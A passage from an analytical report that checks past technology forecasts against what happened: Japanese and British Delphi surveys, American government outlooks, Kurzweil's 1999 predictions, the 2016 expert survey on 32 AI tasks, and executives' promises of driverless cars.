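The surveys' largest omission was AI itself, which had dropped out of their topics by 2010. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (2025), the NISTEP researchers 岸本 and 富澤 (Kishimoto and Tomizawa) searched every Japanese survey for topics that mention AI. They found 13 in 1987, 14 in 1992, 10 in 1997, 5 in 2001, 1 in 2005 and none in 2010. The number then rose to 6, 29 and 44 in the three surveys up to 2025.

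Two years after the survey with no AI topics, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom. The search would miss topics on translation or speech that did not use the term, so finding none does not show that the experts had given up on every AI ability. But the people who draft the topics work from the concerns of their own time, and respondents can only date the topics they are given, so feedback between rounds cannot correct for omissions.

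The experts were similarly short-sighted in their importance ratings. In 1987 they gave an AI that would advise parents and children at home a score of 30 out of 100, the lowest of all 122 AI topics in the surveys. A teaching program with the knowledge of an experienced schoolteacher got 51. People now use chatbots for similar purposes every day.

### Britain tries once

Britain launched its own exercise, Technology Foresight, in 1994. POST's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997) describes 15 panels, each reporting on one part of the economy, and the Royal Society put the number of participants at about 10,000. A defender of the exercise wrote in Times Higher Education that 2,585 people had returned forms for its postal Delphi survey, and that each topic had drawn an average of 57 answers from people with the higher levels of expertise.

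The UK Technology Foresight Programme was meant to decide where research money should go. Keenan, in *Identifying emerging generic technologies at the national level*, attributes the popularity of such exercises to that promise. The link to funding also gave the experts a reason to be hopeful about their own fields, much as DARPA's managers had been when they asked Congress for money. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, assessed the experts' estimates fourteen years after the panels reported, which was early to judge anything they had expected to take longer than a decade or so. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003) records that the programme's second round had no Delphi survey, so Britain has no series of surveys that would show predicted dates slipping.

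### Two American outlooks

The other common kind of government forecast was an outlook written by analysts. The US National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for policymakers, sponsored *The Global Technology Revolution 2020* (2006) from RAND, a research organisation. RAND's analysts considered 56 possible applications of new technology and picked 16 that seemed most likely to be widely available and important by 2020.

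Several of the sixteen involve computing, and those did fairly well. People can get text, music and video almost anywhere on a smartphone, and many wear a smartwatch. Radio tags that track goods from the factory to the shop are common on clothes but rare on groceries. Sensor networks monitor public places in only some cities.

None of the sixteen is a program that learns, translates or converses. By 2020 neural networks were translating web pages, transcribing speech and sorting photographs for billions of people. The omission was more understandable in 2006 than it seems now, because most machine-learning researchers had turned from neural networks to other methods.

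The council's own *Global Trends 2025*, published in 2008, described a world in which everyday things such as food packages and furniture might be networked and robots could help look after old people. Its list of technologies included AI mainly as a component of such robots. The report focused on machines that would replace manual work, but by 2025 software was drafting letters, reports and computer code, while robots in care homes were still a novelty.

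### Kurzweil's 1999 lists

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had built some of the first machines to read print aloud and recognise speech, described life in 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). His detailed, present-tense descriptions have made the book one of the most thoroughly checked forecasts in the field. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he began studying technological change because he thought technology businesses usually failed because of bad timing. Getting the dates right was therefore central to his forecasts.

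Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split Kurzweil's claims for 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate each from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Nine people volunteered, and one rated all 172. They judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, judged 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false.

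In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, this time with 105 statements and 34 assessors who made 3,078 judgements in total. About 12 per cent of the judgements were "true", another 12 per cent "weakly true", and half "false". The assessors agreed unanimously on five statements, all false and all about three-dimensional images or virtual touch. Their instructions were to judge the statements against 2019 itself. This mattered because most meetings and lessons moved online a few months later, as Kurzweil had predicted. The cause was the pandemic, which had nothing to do with his argument.

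### Hardware and use

Kurzweil expected the speed of computers per dollar to rise exponentially, with the rate itself increasing, and derived much of the rest of his forecast from that. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to perform a trillion calculations a second in 2009. This prediction was met, since a graphics card that fast went on sale for about $200 in 2008.

Kurzweil expected a $1,000 device to equal the human brain in 2019, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a sceptical blog post, compares this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion. A graphics card is a fairer comparison. In 2019, the best card available for about $1,000 in 1999 money did about 13 trillion calculations a second, so his figure was about 1,500 times too high. By 2025 the same money bought about 105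 trillion, which cut the gap to a factor of 190. At that pace the claim will come true in the early 2040s, more than twenty years late.

Kurzweil fitted a curve to past gains in chip speed without asking what produced them. Smaller transistors had always used proportionally less power, which let designers run them faster, but that was ending. Dan Luu, a programmer who scored a set of futurists' predictions in 2022, recalls that undergraduate courses at the time already taught that the gains were about to slow.

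Two of his claims about how people would use technology failed in a different way, because the technology existed in 2019 but few people chose it. *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019* quotes him as saying that displays in glasses and contact lenses would be the main way of dealing with computers and with other people, and that most interaction with computers would be through gesture and speech. He also said that people would be starting to have relationships with automated companions, teachers and lovers. He claimed only that such relationships would be beginning, and Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a friend, had been available since 2017.

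Unlike the government analysts, Kurzweil also named neural networks. He expected them to take up most computing in 2019, together with genetic algorithms, which improve a program by a kind of artificial breeding. Genetic algorithms stayed marginal, and neural networks did not take up most of the world's computing by 2019, though they have probably taken up most of the capacity added since the early 2020s. The useful conversation and translation he foresaw arrived without a $1,000 computer as powerful as a human brain, because companies ran the models in data centres and let people use them over the internet.

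### Why the grades differ so much

Kurzweil judged 102 of 108 of his own predictions correct, or 127 of 147 (86 per cent) by another count. Luu checked the list of predictions that a supporter had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure and found 7 per cent of them accurate.

Leniency about dates explains little of this. Of the 127 predictions that Kurzweil's side counts as correct, 12 were off by a year or two. Without those 12, his score would still be 78 per cent.

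Part of the gap also comes from how graders divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, for a score of one out of two. A grader who treated the sentence as a single prediction would give it zero. Splitting long passages into sentences generally helps the forecaster, because the passages contain obvious statements as well as bold ones.

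The rest depends on how the wording is interpreted. If "people use X" means that some people do, it is enough that a product is on sale somewhere, which is roughly the test Kott and Perconti applied to weapons. If it means that people typically do, the product must be in widespread use. A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seemed to call things "common" if anyone sold them. Commenters also suggested that the volunteers might not have known of the newest products or might have enjoyed being sceptical. One proposed showing them Kurzweil's defence of each claim to see how many grades would change, which would have been a good test.

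The outside grades are more accurate for this book. Kurzweil wrote about what most people, most text and most transactions would be like, not about whether certain devices would be on sale, and a reader in 1999 would have taken him literally.

Luu's other scores should be read with the same caution. Michio Kaku, a physicist who popularises science, scored 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, while the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, largely by betting against other people's rash predictions. Luu took the futurists from a Wikipedia list but picked the better forecasters from memory, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Luu attributes the difference to the poor forecasters applying one big idea to every subject and never studying their own mistakes, while the good ones knew their subject in detail.

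### The verdicts

These verdicts are separate from the official panels' and the volunteers' grades.

| Kind | Claim | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information tasks | Japan, 1992: phone that interprets between English and Japanese | 2008 | On sale from 2012 | Met late, about four years |
| Information tasks | Japan, 1992: checking tools make large software free of errors | 2009 | Large programs still have errors | Not met |
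| Physical tasks | Japan, 1992: multi-purpose nursing robots | 2003 | Single-purpose aids only | Not met |
| Adoption | Japan, 1992: office staff widely work from home | 2003 | Widespread from 2020 | Met late, about 17 years |
| Adoption | Japan and Germany: people widely search the world's data without naming a database | About 2003 | Web search engines | Met by its date |
| Information tasks | Japan and Germany: practical programs written automatically from specifications | Probably by 2010 | Language models, 2021–23 | Met late, more than ten years |
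| Adoption | RAND: access to information anywhere | 2020 | Smartphones | Met by its date |
| Adoption | RAND: radio tags track retail goods | 2020 | Common on clothes, rare on food | Partly met |
| Physical tasks | National Intelligence Council: robots could help care for old people | 2025 | Trials and a few products | Too vague to judge |
| Hardware | Kurzweil: a trillion calculations a second for $1,000 | 2009 | Passed in 2008 | Met by its date |
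| Hardware | Kurzweil: a $1,000 device equals the brain | 2019 | Too high by a factor of about 190 in 2025 | Not met |
| Information tasks | Kurzweil: most computing goes to neural networks and genetic algorithms | 2019 | Neural networks only, and later | Partly met |
| Adoption | Kurzweil: glasses and contact lenses are the main display | 2019 | Phones and flat screens | Not met |
| Adoption | Kurzweil: people begin relationships with automated companions | 2019 | Replika, from 2017 | Met by its date |

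### Did the panels beat the lone forecaster?

The expert panels had a headline score of 70 per cent, compared with somewhere between 24 and 42 per cent for Kurzweil. But the scores are not directly comparable, because only Kurzweil's takes dates into account.

Japan's 1992 survey and Kurzweil's list for 2019 are the closest to a fair comparison, since judges assessed both about twenty years later. The panels judged 10 per cent of the Japanese topics fully realised, and 12 per cent of the ratings from Armstrong's assessors were "true". The Japanese survey did better almost entirely in the middle grade, with 58 per cent of topics partly realised against 12 per cent of ratings for "weakly true". Some of that difference must be real, because the Japanese topics were more cautious than Kurzweil's. Some of it arose because the panels were lenient towards their own profession's forecasts, and nobody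 has had the same judges assess both lists.

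## The dates AI researchers gave in 2016 for 32 tasks

In the spring of 2016, researchers at Oxford, Yale and the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning specialists for dates and probabilities on 32 tasks with fairly exact wording. Japan's panels and Kurzweil gave years without saying how sure they were. Most of the survey's dates had passed by the middle of 2026, so it is one of the better tests of how well AI experts forecast their own field.

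### The survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21 per cent) replied, most of whom worked at universities. The survey took about 12 minutes, and each person saw only four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random. Between 24 and 52 people judged each task.

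A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it in under a year of trying, whether or not any lab wanted to. This definition is sensible for measuring technical progress, but it makes the forecasts hard to check, because a task may be feasible and still not have been done if no lab has tried it.

Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's median answers for folding laundry were 2, 5.5 and 10 years. They gave 28 of the 32 tasks an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

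### Levermore's score of February 2023

Levermore judged that machines could do 10 of the tasks and estimated that the experts had expected about nine by then. He based the estimate on the half of the experts who gave years, and counted only dates within five and a half years of the survey to allow for the year that a lab might need.

He gave each task the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed, or 10 per cent if no date had. This put 24 tasks at 10 per cent, seven at 50 per cent and one, winning at poker, at 90 per cent. Six of the 24 tasks at 10 per cent had happened, and each added 0.81 to the total. The seven at 50 per cent added 0.25 each, whatever the outcome, and the other 19 tasks added 0.01 each. The total is 6.8, and dividing by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21.

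Levermore then moved all the dates to test whether the experts had generally been too early or too late. They would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected progress to be 1.5 times as fast. Changing the dates by a factor of 1.2 in either direction gave 0.25 and 0.24. So the experts had the overall pace about right.

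The experts were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave every task the same chance, nine in 32, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts' score. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks once and got 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. He acknowledges that his rounding penalises the experts, because it turns a 45 per cent chance into 10 per cent.

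Levermore first published a score of 0.19. Scott Alexander, a blogger who was grading the same tasks for a magazine, then disputed several verdicts in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and Levermore reversed two of them. He stopped counting StarCraft, a strategy game, as done, and started counting the task of explaining a game-playing program's moves, partly because ChatGPT had explained its moves well when he played Scrabble with it. The number of finished tasks stayed at 10. The score rose to 0.21 entirely because of the explanation task, since StarCraft was one of the tasks at 50 per cent and its verdict cannot affect the score.

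Each additional unlikely task that a judge counts as done adds 0.025 to the score. Counting the essay task would make the score 0.24, as Levermore acknowledged. He considered counts of up to 15 finished tasks defensible. If the five extra tasks were all unlikely ones, the score would be 0.34, much worse than always saying 50 per cent.

Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *Through a Glass Darkly* with a simpler method. He compared the median date for each task with the year AI achieved it, and found that six tasks were achieved earlier than expected and six later. Only one task, Angry Birds, had not been achieved by the date the experts were 90 per cent sure it would be.

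### Language, speech and code

The verdicts for December 2026 below are separate from Levermore's and Alexander's. In these verdicts, the median counts as the claimed date, so a ten-year median means the middle of 2026.

The translation task required work "about as good as a human who is fluent in both languages" but has no training as a translator, for most kinds of text and most popular languages. The median forecast was 2023. Early that year, after a few quick tests, Alexander thought ChatGPT already met this standard. Levermore disagreed because three bilingual friends all believed they could still do better on web pages. Language models have improved a great deal since, and the standard is an untrained bilingual, so the forecast was right to within about a year.

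For the transcription task, AI had to match an ordinary person at writing down what speakers with different accents say against background noise. Levermore counted this as done in 2022 because OpenAI's Whisper came close to professional transcribers, who are better than typical people. One commenter tried Whisper on a noisy recording and thought it did worse than an ordinary listener would. The dispute no longer matters much, because speech recognition kept improving and the researchers' median date was 2026.

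The survey's essay task called for a high-school history essay that would "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI had not yet done this, because he could find no essay written wholly by ChatGPT that had earned a high mark. A commenter then had ChatGPT write on the survey's own example, whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher marked the essay 5 out of 9. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Levermore replied that it probably met the standard. The survey's median forecast was seven years, which was almost exactly right. Plagiarism detectors in 2016 checked for copied passages, which a language model's essay usually doesn't contain, and detectors of AI writing came later.

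The Python task was to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple jobs such as sorting a list. OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021, five years before the median forecast. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that the system was supposed to have only a definition of a sorted list and some examples, whereas Codex had trained on public code full of sorting programs. Levermore answered that the restriction applies only while the system does the task, as when a StarCraft program has to play from a video of the screen. His reading seems more natural, though the respondents in 2016 probably imagined a program that worked out the method itself.

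The two song tasks are harder to judge. One asked for a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and the other for a song that experienced listeners could not tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. Since 2024 companies such as Suno and Udio have sold programs that make a complete song, with vocals, from a short description. In November 2025 a song by an AI act called Breaking Rust topped a Billboard chart of country music downloads, which takes only a few thousand sales. Reaching the Top 40 depends on promotion as well as quality, so nobody can tell which of the millions of unheard songs were good enough. Nobody seems to have run the listening test that the second task requires, partly because the companies block requests to imitate named artists.

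Several other tasks in this group lack a proper test. They include deciphering a newly discovered language from a single translated document, learning to translate a language from subtitled films alone, and handling telephone banking as well as a person "without annoying customers more than humans". Klarna, a payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, but in 2025 it resumed hiring people because quality had suffered.

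### Games

The survey's clearest overestimates of AI progress were for games. The experts expected programs to beat the best players on new levels of Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult, by 2020. They gave a 90 per cent chance of this happening by 2022. People were still winning when Alexander and Levermore checked in 2023, and no lab has announced a winning program since.

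AI probably hadn't mastered Angry Birds because no major lab was interested. The game is unlikely to be too hard, since its rules are simple and a program can tell at once whether a shot worked. Levermore guessed that if top labs had tried, they would have had a 40 to 50 per cent chance of managing two of four neglected tasks within a year: Angry Birds, laundry, learning Atari games quickly, and winning at Go with no more practice games than a human champion plays.

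StarCraft 2 is a better example because a lab did try. The task was to beat the best players "at least 50% of the time, given a video of the screen", and the median forecast was 2021. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players, but it did not reliably beat the very best, and it received information directly from the game instead of from the screen. DeepMind then moved on to other work. One commenter argued that the task was feasible anyway, because AlphaStar would have been much stronger if DeepMind had not limited how fast it could act.

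The forecasts were too late for one Atari task and too early for the other. The median date for programs to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, using no game-specific knowledge, was 2026. Levermore's table lists this as not done in 2023, but DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard research set in 2020. The task would remain open only if it covered every Atari game ever sold. The other task was to beat novices at half the games after 20 minutes of practice, and its median date was 2021. That year, EfficientZero beat the human benchmark on the typical game after two hours of practice, six times the limit.

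Programs won at poker on time, in 2019. Researchers also estimated when a program could play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice after less than ten minutes. The nearest test now is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on it with a special setup. Those puzzles are much simpler than most commercial games, so the task remains open.

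### Laundry, LEGO and running

Folding laundry was the robotics task that the experts expected soonest. They gave an even chance that by the end of 2021 a robot would do it "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". In 2024, robots from the start-up Physical Intelligence folded shirts and trousers from a dryer, but slowly. In 2025 another start-up, Dyna Robotics, reported that its robot had folded napkins for 24 hours at about 60 per cent of a person's speed, but napkins are much easier to fold than shirts. No public demonstration has matched a shop assistant on ordinary clothes, so the forecast was at least five years too early.

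AI researchers gave 2026 as the date by which AI would be able to assemble "any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions, using non-specialized robotics hardware". Robots can build small brick structures that researchers have chosen for them, but they are still far from assembling any given set from its instructions.

Respondents who gave percentages thought the running task the least likely of the three. It required a two-legged robot to beat "the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". The half of the experts who gave years put the median at 2026, while the others gave it a 30 per cent chance by then. In April 2026, the winner of a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record of 57:20. At its average pace of about 2:23 per kilometre, it would cover five kilometres in just under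 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of 12:49. Nobody has staged the exact race in the survey, but a robot that can hold that pace for 21 kilometres can surely hold it for five.

This result was hard to predict from the previous year's race, which the best robot finished in 2 hours 40 minutes. Running probably advanced faster than folding because a running robot repeats one movement on hard, predictable ground, so engineers can train it for the equivalent of many years in a simulator. Cloth changes shape each time a robot touches it, and simulators model it poorly.

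### Mathematics

The experts made their largest errors in mathematics. One task was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a six-hour exam of 12 problems for North American undergraduates. The median forecast was 35 years, or 2051, with only a 10 per cent chance within 15 years.

Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's program solved all 12 problems on the Putnam exam of 6 December 2025, eight of them within the exam time. A proctor relayed the problems as each half of the exam began, and the program wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), the top score among 4,335 students was 110 out of 120 and the median was 2.

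Eight complete answers would be worth 80 points, less than the best students score, so the program did not win the exam under its time limit. One of its proofs took 518 minutes. But the survey did not mention time, and its definition of feasible allows a year of further work, so the forecast was about 25 years too late. Google has since solved the same 12 problems with a general-purpose language model that checks its work in Lean, according to traeai's *什么是 Putnam 2025*.

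The hardest mathematics task was to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". The median estimate was 50 years, or 2066. Respondents who gave percentages put the chance of AI doing this by 2026 at 5 per cent, the same as for the Putnam.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős had conjectured that, among n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reported that in October OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to mathematical problems.

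Tests on fresh problems suggest that this has become routine. In the June 2026 round of First Proof, in which mathematicians set AI systems ten problems from research, the best model solved six or seven (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In the October results, the best system solved nine of ten in 24 hours with no human help, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36 (First Proof, 2026). Each problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages, which is shorter than many papers in top journals. The reviewers were unhappy with the writing and judged that only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

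The survey's other conditions are harder to judge. People posed most of the problems that AI has solved, including the unit distance problem, which came from Erdős. A mathematician also guided the most famous result. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge, who announced the proof in November with Anthropic's Claude, described steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the forecaster had decided this was wrong, but then found the case "a bit more ambiguous" than expected.

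A strict judge could wait to count the task as done until a system regularly finds its own questions and answers them well enough for a journal to publish. But the survey asked only whether a well-funded lab could achieve this within a year, and a lab whose model can settle a famous 80-year-old question could very probably get it to propose a decent theorem. The fairest verdict is that the task happened about 40 years before the median forecast.

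A much larger group of researchers made the same mistake seven years later, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the questions in the autumn of 2023. They expected AI to take 22 years to do the theorem task and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. AI solved a long-standing problem in three years, though with a mathematician's help.

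A program that writes a proof in Lean can check it almost immediately and with little computation, so it can try thousands of times, an advantage it lacks when folding a shirt. Respondents in 2016 may have ranked tasks by how hard people find them, which would put folding a shirt among the earliest tasks and research mathematics last.

### Two ways of asking for the same forecast

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists answers to questions that asked for years and to questions that asked for percentages, and the two sets often imply different forecasts. If the median respondent thinks a task has an even chance within ten years, the median answer to "how likely is it within ten years?" should be 50 per cent.

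For fifteen of the tasks, the respondents who gave years had a median of exactly ten. The other respondents, who gave percentages, put the chance within ten years below 50 per cent for seven of those tasks, at exactly 50 for five, and above 50 for three. The lowest was 20 per cent, for working out the physical laws of a virtual world. This pattern fits Levermore's conclusion, from checking ten tasks, that the percentage question often, but not always, produces later dates.

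The gap was wider for the tasks that people expected soonest. Respondents who gave years were at least 90 per cent sure that nine tasks, including laundry, StarCraft and telephone banking, would be feasible within ten years. Those who gave percentages put the average chance for these tasks at 57 per cent. AI has clearly achieved four of the nine and has not achieved four others, and telephone banking is uncertain, so the percentage group was closer to the truth. However, the respondents who gave years were right about the essay task, which the percentage group gave a 25 per cent chance by 2026.

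Grace and her colleagues did not know which wording was more accurate, so they averaged the two. This is why different dates circulate for the same task. The essay date is 2023 in Levermore's table but 2026 in the 2017 paper, and by the paper's method only 20 tasks, not 28, had an even chance within ten years. The wording also shifted the survey's dates for human-level AI.

Each median also depends on few people. Thirty researchers judged the laundry task and 45 judged the Putnam task, and only about half of each group answered any given version of the question.

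### Did the errors cancel out?

The table compares the main forecasts with what had happened by December 2026. The third column gives the answers of the respondents who estimated percentages.

| Task | Median date | Chance by mid-2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 2023 | 50% | Met by its date, or about a year late |
| Transcribe like a typical person | 2026 | 65% | Happened sooner than claimed, by up to four years |
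| High-school history essay | 2023 | 25% | Met by its date |
| Simple Python programs | 2026 | 50% | Happened sooner than claimed, by five years |
| Top 40 song | 2026 | 27.5% | Too vague to judge |
| Song like a particular artist's | 2026 | 60% | Too vague to judge |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 50% | Happened sooner than claimed, by six years |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | 40% | Not met |
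| StarCraft 2 from the screen | 2021 | 70% | Not met |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 90% | Not met |
| Fold laundry | 2021 | 55% | Not met |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 57.5% | Not met |
| Outrun people over 5 km | 2026 | 30% | Met by its date |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 5% | Happened sooner than claimed, by about 25 years |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 5% | Happened sooner than claimed, by about 40 years |

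Of the 32 tasks, 18 have clearly happened, seven are open and seven have not happened. The 18 include the ten that Levermore marked as done, although some of those are debatable. For example, his evidence for the list-sorting task was a sorting program that engineers had designed around a learned component, while the task called for a system that discovers the method. The 18 also include two tasks that he marked as not done: reading a text aloud like a voice actor, and recognising an object after seeing one picture of it. Current speech and image models do both well enough that a lab could very likely pass the test.

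The experts who gave years expected about 18 of the 32 tasks to be done by now, if we interpolate the probabilities between their dates. The actual number is between 18 and 25, so their total looks very good, but their Brier score is poor. By Levermore's rounding method, it was 0.21 in 2023 and is now between 0.30 and 0.35, depending on how the unresolved tasks turn out. The respondents who gave percentages expected 13 tasks and score between 0.30 and 0.39. Both groups did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent.

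Changing the disputed verdicts mostly has little effect on these scores. Counting the theorem task as not achieved lowers both to between 0.27 and 0.28 at best. Counting the four unachieved game tasks as feasible, on the grounds that labs lost interest in them, hardly changes the percentage group's score. The 90 per cent for Angry Birds would become accurate, but the 10 per cent for Go would become a large error.

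| Group | Tasks | Expected by mid-2026 | Happened | Open | Not happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, questions and code | 13 | 5.2 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Songs | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Games | 8 | 3.9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Robots | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The expected numbers in this table are sums of the percentages. By this measure, the experts greatly underestimated progress in language, images and mathematics. Levermore noticed in 2023 that text and code were ahead of the forecasts while games and robotics were behind. The errors in each direction were about equal then, so the experts could be right on average. Since then, language and mathematics have moved much further ahead of the forecasts.

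The record on robots is less one-sided than the laundry example suggests. The experts expected one or two of the three robot tasks to be achieved, and one was, but it was the one they thought least likely. Three tasks are too few to say much about robotics in general. Most of the overestimates were for games, where part of the problem was that the forecasters could not know what labs would want to work on.

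Alexander gives another reason to doubt that the good average of 2023 reflected skill. When Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, respondents predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, though a program had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months later and, by his count, completed five tasks that respondents had placed four to ten years away. The predicted date for laundry had moved from 2021 to 2027, still about five years off. Alexander suspects that people say three years for a task that sounds easy, five to ten for a moderate one and fifty for a hard one, whatever year they are asked. If so, the researchers did well in 2016 because many of the moderate tasks happened to be about seven years away.

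## Driverless cars and the general AI reports of 2016

The 32 tasks in the 2016 survey did not include driving a car, although companies had spent several years announcing dates for driverless cars. American lawmakers had set a date for driverless military vehicles even earlier.

### A law and three races

DARPA cancelled its driverless land vehicle in 1988. *Public Law 106-398* (2000), which authorised U.S. defence spending for 2001, set a new target for a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. Congress added at least $146 million to speed up the technology.

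Remotely controlled vehicles counted as unmanned, so Congress's goals did not require vehicles that could drive themselves. The armed forces still missed both goals by a wide margin. In 2015 American soldiers had thousands of small robots for searching buildings and disposing of bombs, but their tanks and armoured vehicles all had crews. The Air Force flew armed drones but still relied on crewed aircraft to attack well-defended targets deep in enemy territory.

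To help reach the 2015 goal, DARPA offered prizes for driverless vehicles. Fifteen started the first race, a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, in March 2004, and the best got a little over seven miles. Five finished a similar course in October 2005. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base in California. Vehicles had six hours to cover about 60 miles while obeying traffic rules among cars with human drivers, and six finished.

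Google hired leading members of these teams and started its own project in 2009. Its cars had driven 1.5 million miles by 2016, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. For the report, a panel of 17 experts convened by Stanford University described a typical North American city fifteen years ahead. The panel noted that in 2000 few people had predicted that mainstream companies would be developing and deploying driverless cars by 2015. Earlier forecasts had therefore put these cars too far in the future, which may have encouraged companies to be bolder.

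### What the companies promised

The verdicts below are as of January 2026. A competitor's success does not count toward a company's promise about its own product.

| Company | Claim | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can experience driverless cars | 2017 | Driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix from October 2020 | Met late, about three years |
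| Nissan, 2013 | Affordable self-driving in several models | 2020 | Driver assistance only | Not met |
| Toyota, 2015 | Car drives itself along motorways | About 2020 | On sale in 2021, but the driver must watch the road | Met late, about a year, if a watching driver is allowed |
| BMW, Intel and Mobileye, 2016 | Fully automated driving in mass-produced cars | 2021 | BMW's new model that year needed an attentive driver | Not met |
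| Ford, 2016 | Taxis without steering wheel or pedals, in high volume | 2021 | Ford's driverless-car venture closed in 2022 | Not met |
| Honda, 2017 | Highly automated motorway driving | 2020 | 100 cars for lease in Japan from March 2021, automated in traffic jams only | Partly met, a few months late |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities | 2019 | Small paid service in San Francisco, 2022–23 | Not met |
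| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | About 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 | Not met |

Google's project became Waymo. Its missed target is the most informative, because Waymo had the best technology and was about to open a service when it set the target.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) covers a larger sample, 20 forecasts by senior executives collected by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none as fulfilled. His test is stricter than the table's, because he does not accept a car as driverless if it can call on a person for help. The forecasts that came closest, from Toyota and Honda, were for motorway driving with a driver still in the seat.

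At the start of 2026, Waymo carried paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Brooks cites estimates from August 2025 that add up to 1,836 cars, and says Waymo planned to add five more cities during 2026. Zoox, which Amazon owns, gave free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla's taxis in Austin still had an employee in the front seat when they carried customers.

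Waymo gave about 14 million paid rides in 2025, or some 38,000 a day, about 4% of the million a day it had talked of. Its cars drove very roughly 100 million miles without a driver that year, while Americans drove more than 3 trillion miles, so about one mile in 30,000 was driverless. Even if Waymo grew tenfold in 2026, the share would be about one in 3,000. Driverless cars also operate in China, where the search company Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025, but they are still a very small part of transport everywhere.

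### From a demonstration to a service

A race shows that a car can complete one course on one day, whereas a taxi company has to show that its cars rarely kill anyone. In the mid-2010s about 1.1 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, the chance of its covering n miles without a death would be

e^(−λn), with λ = 1.1 per 100 million miles

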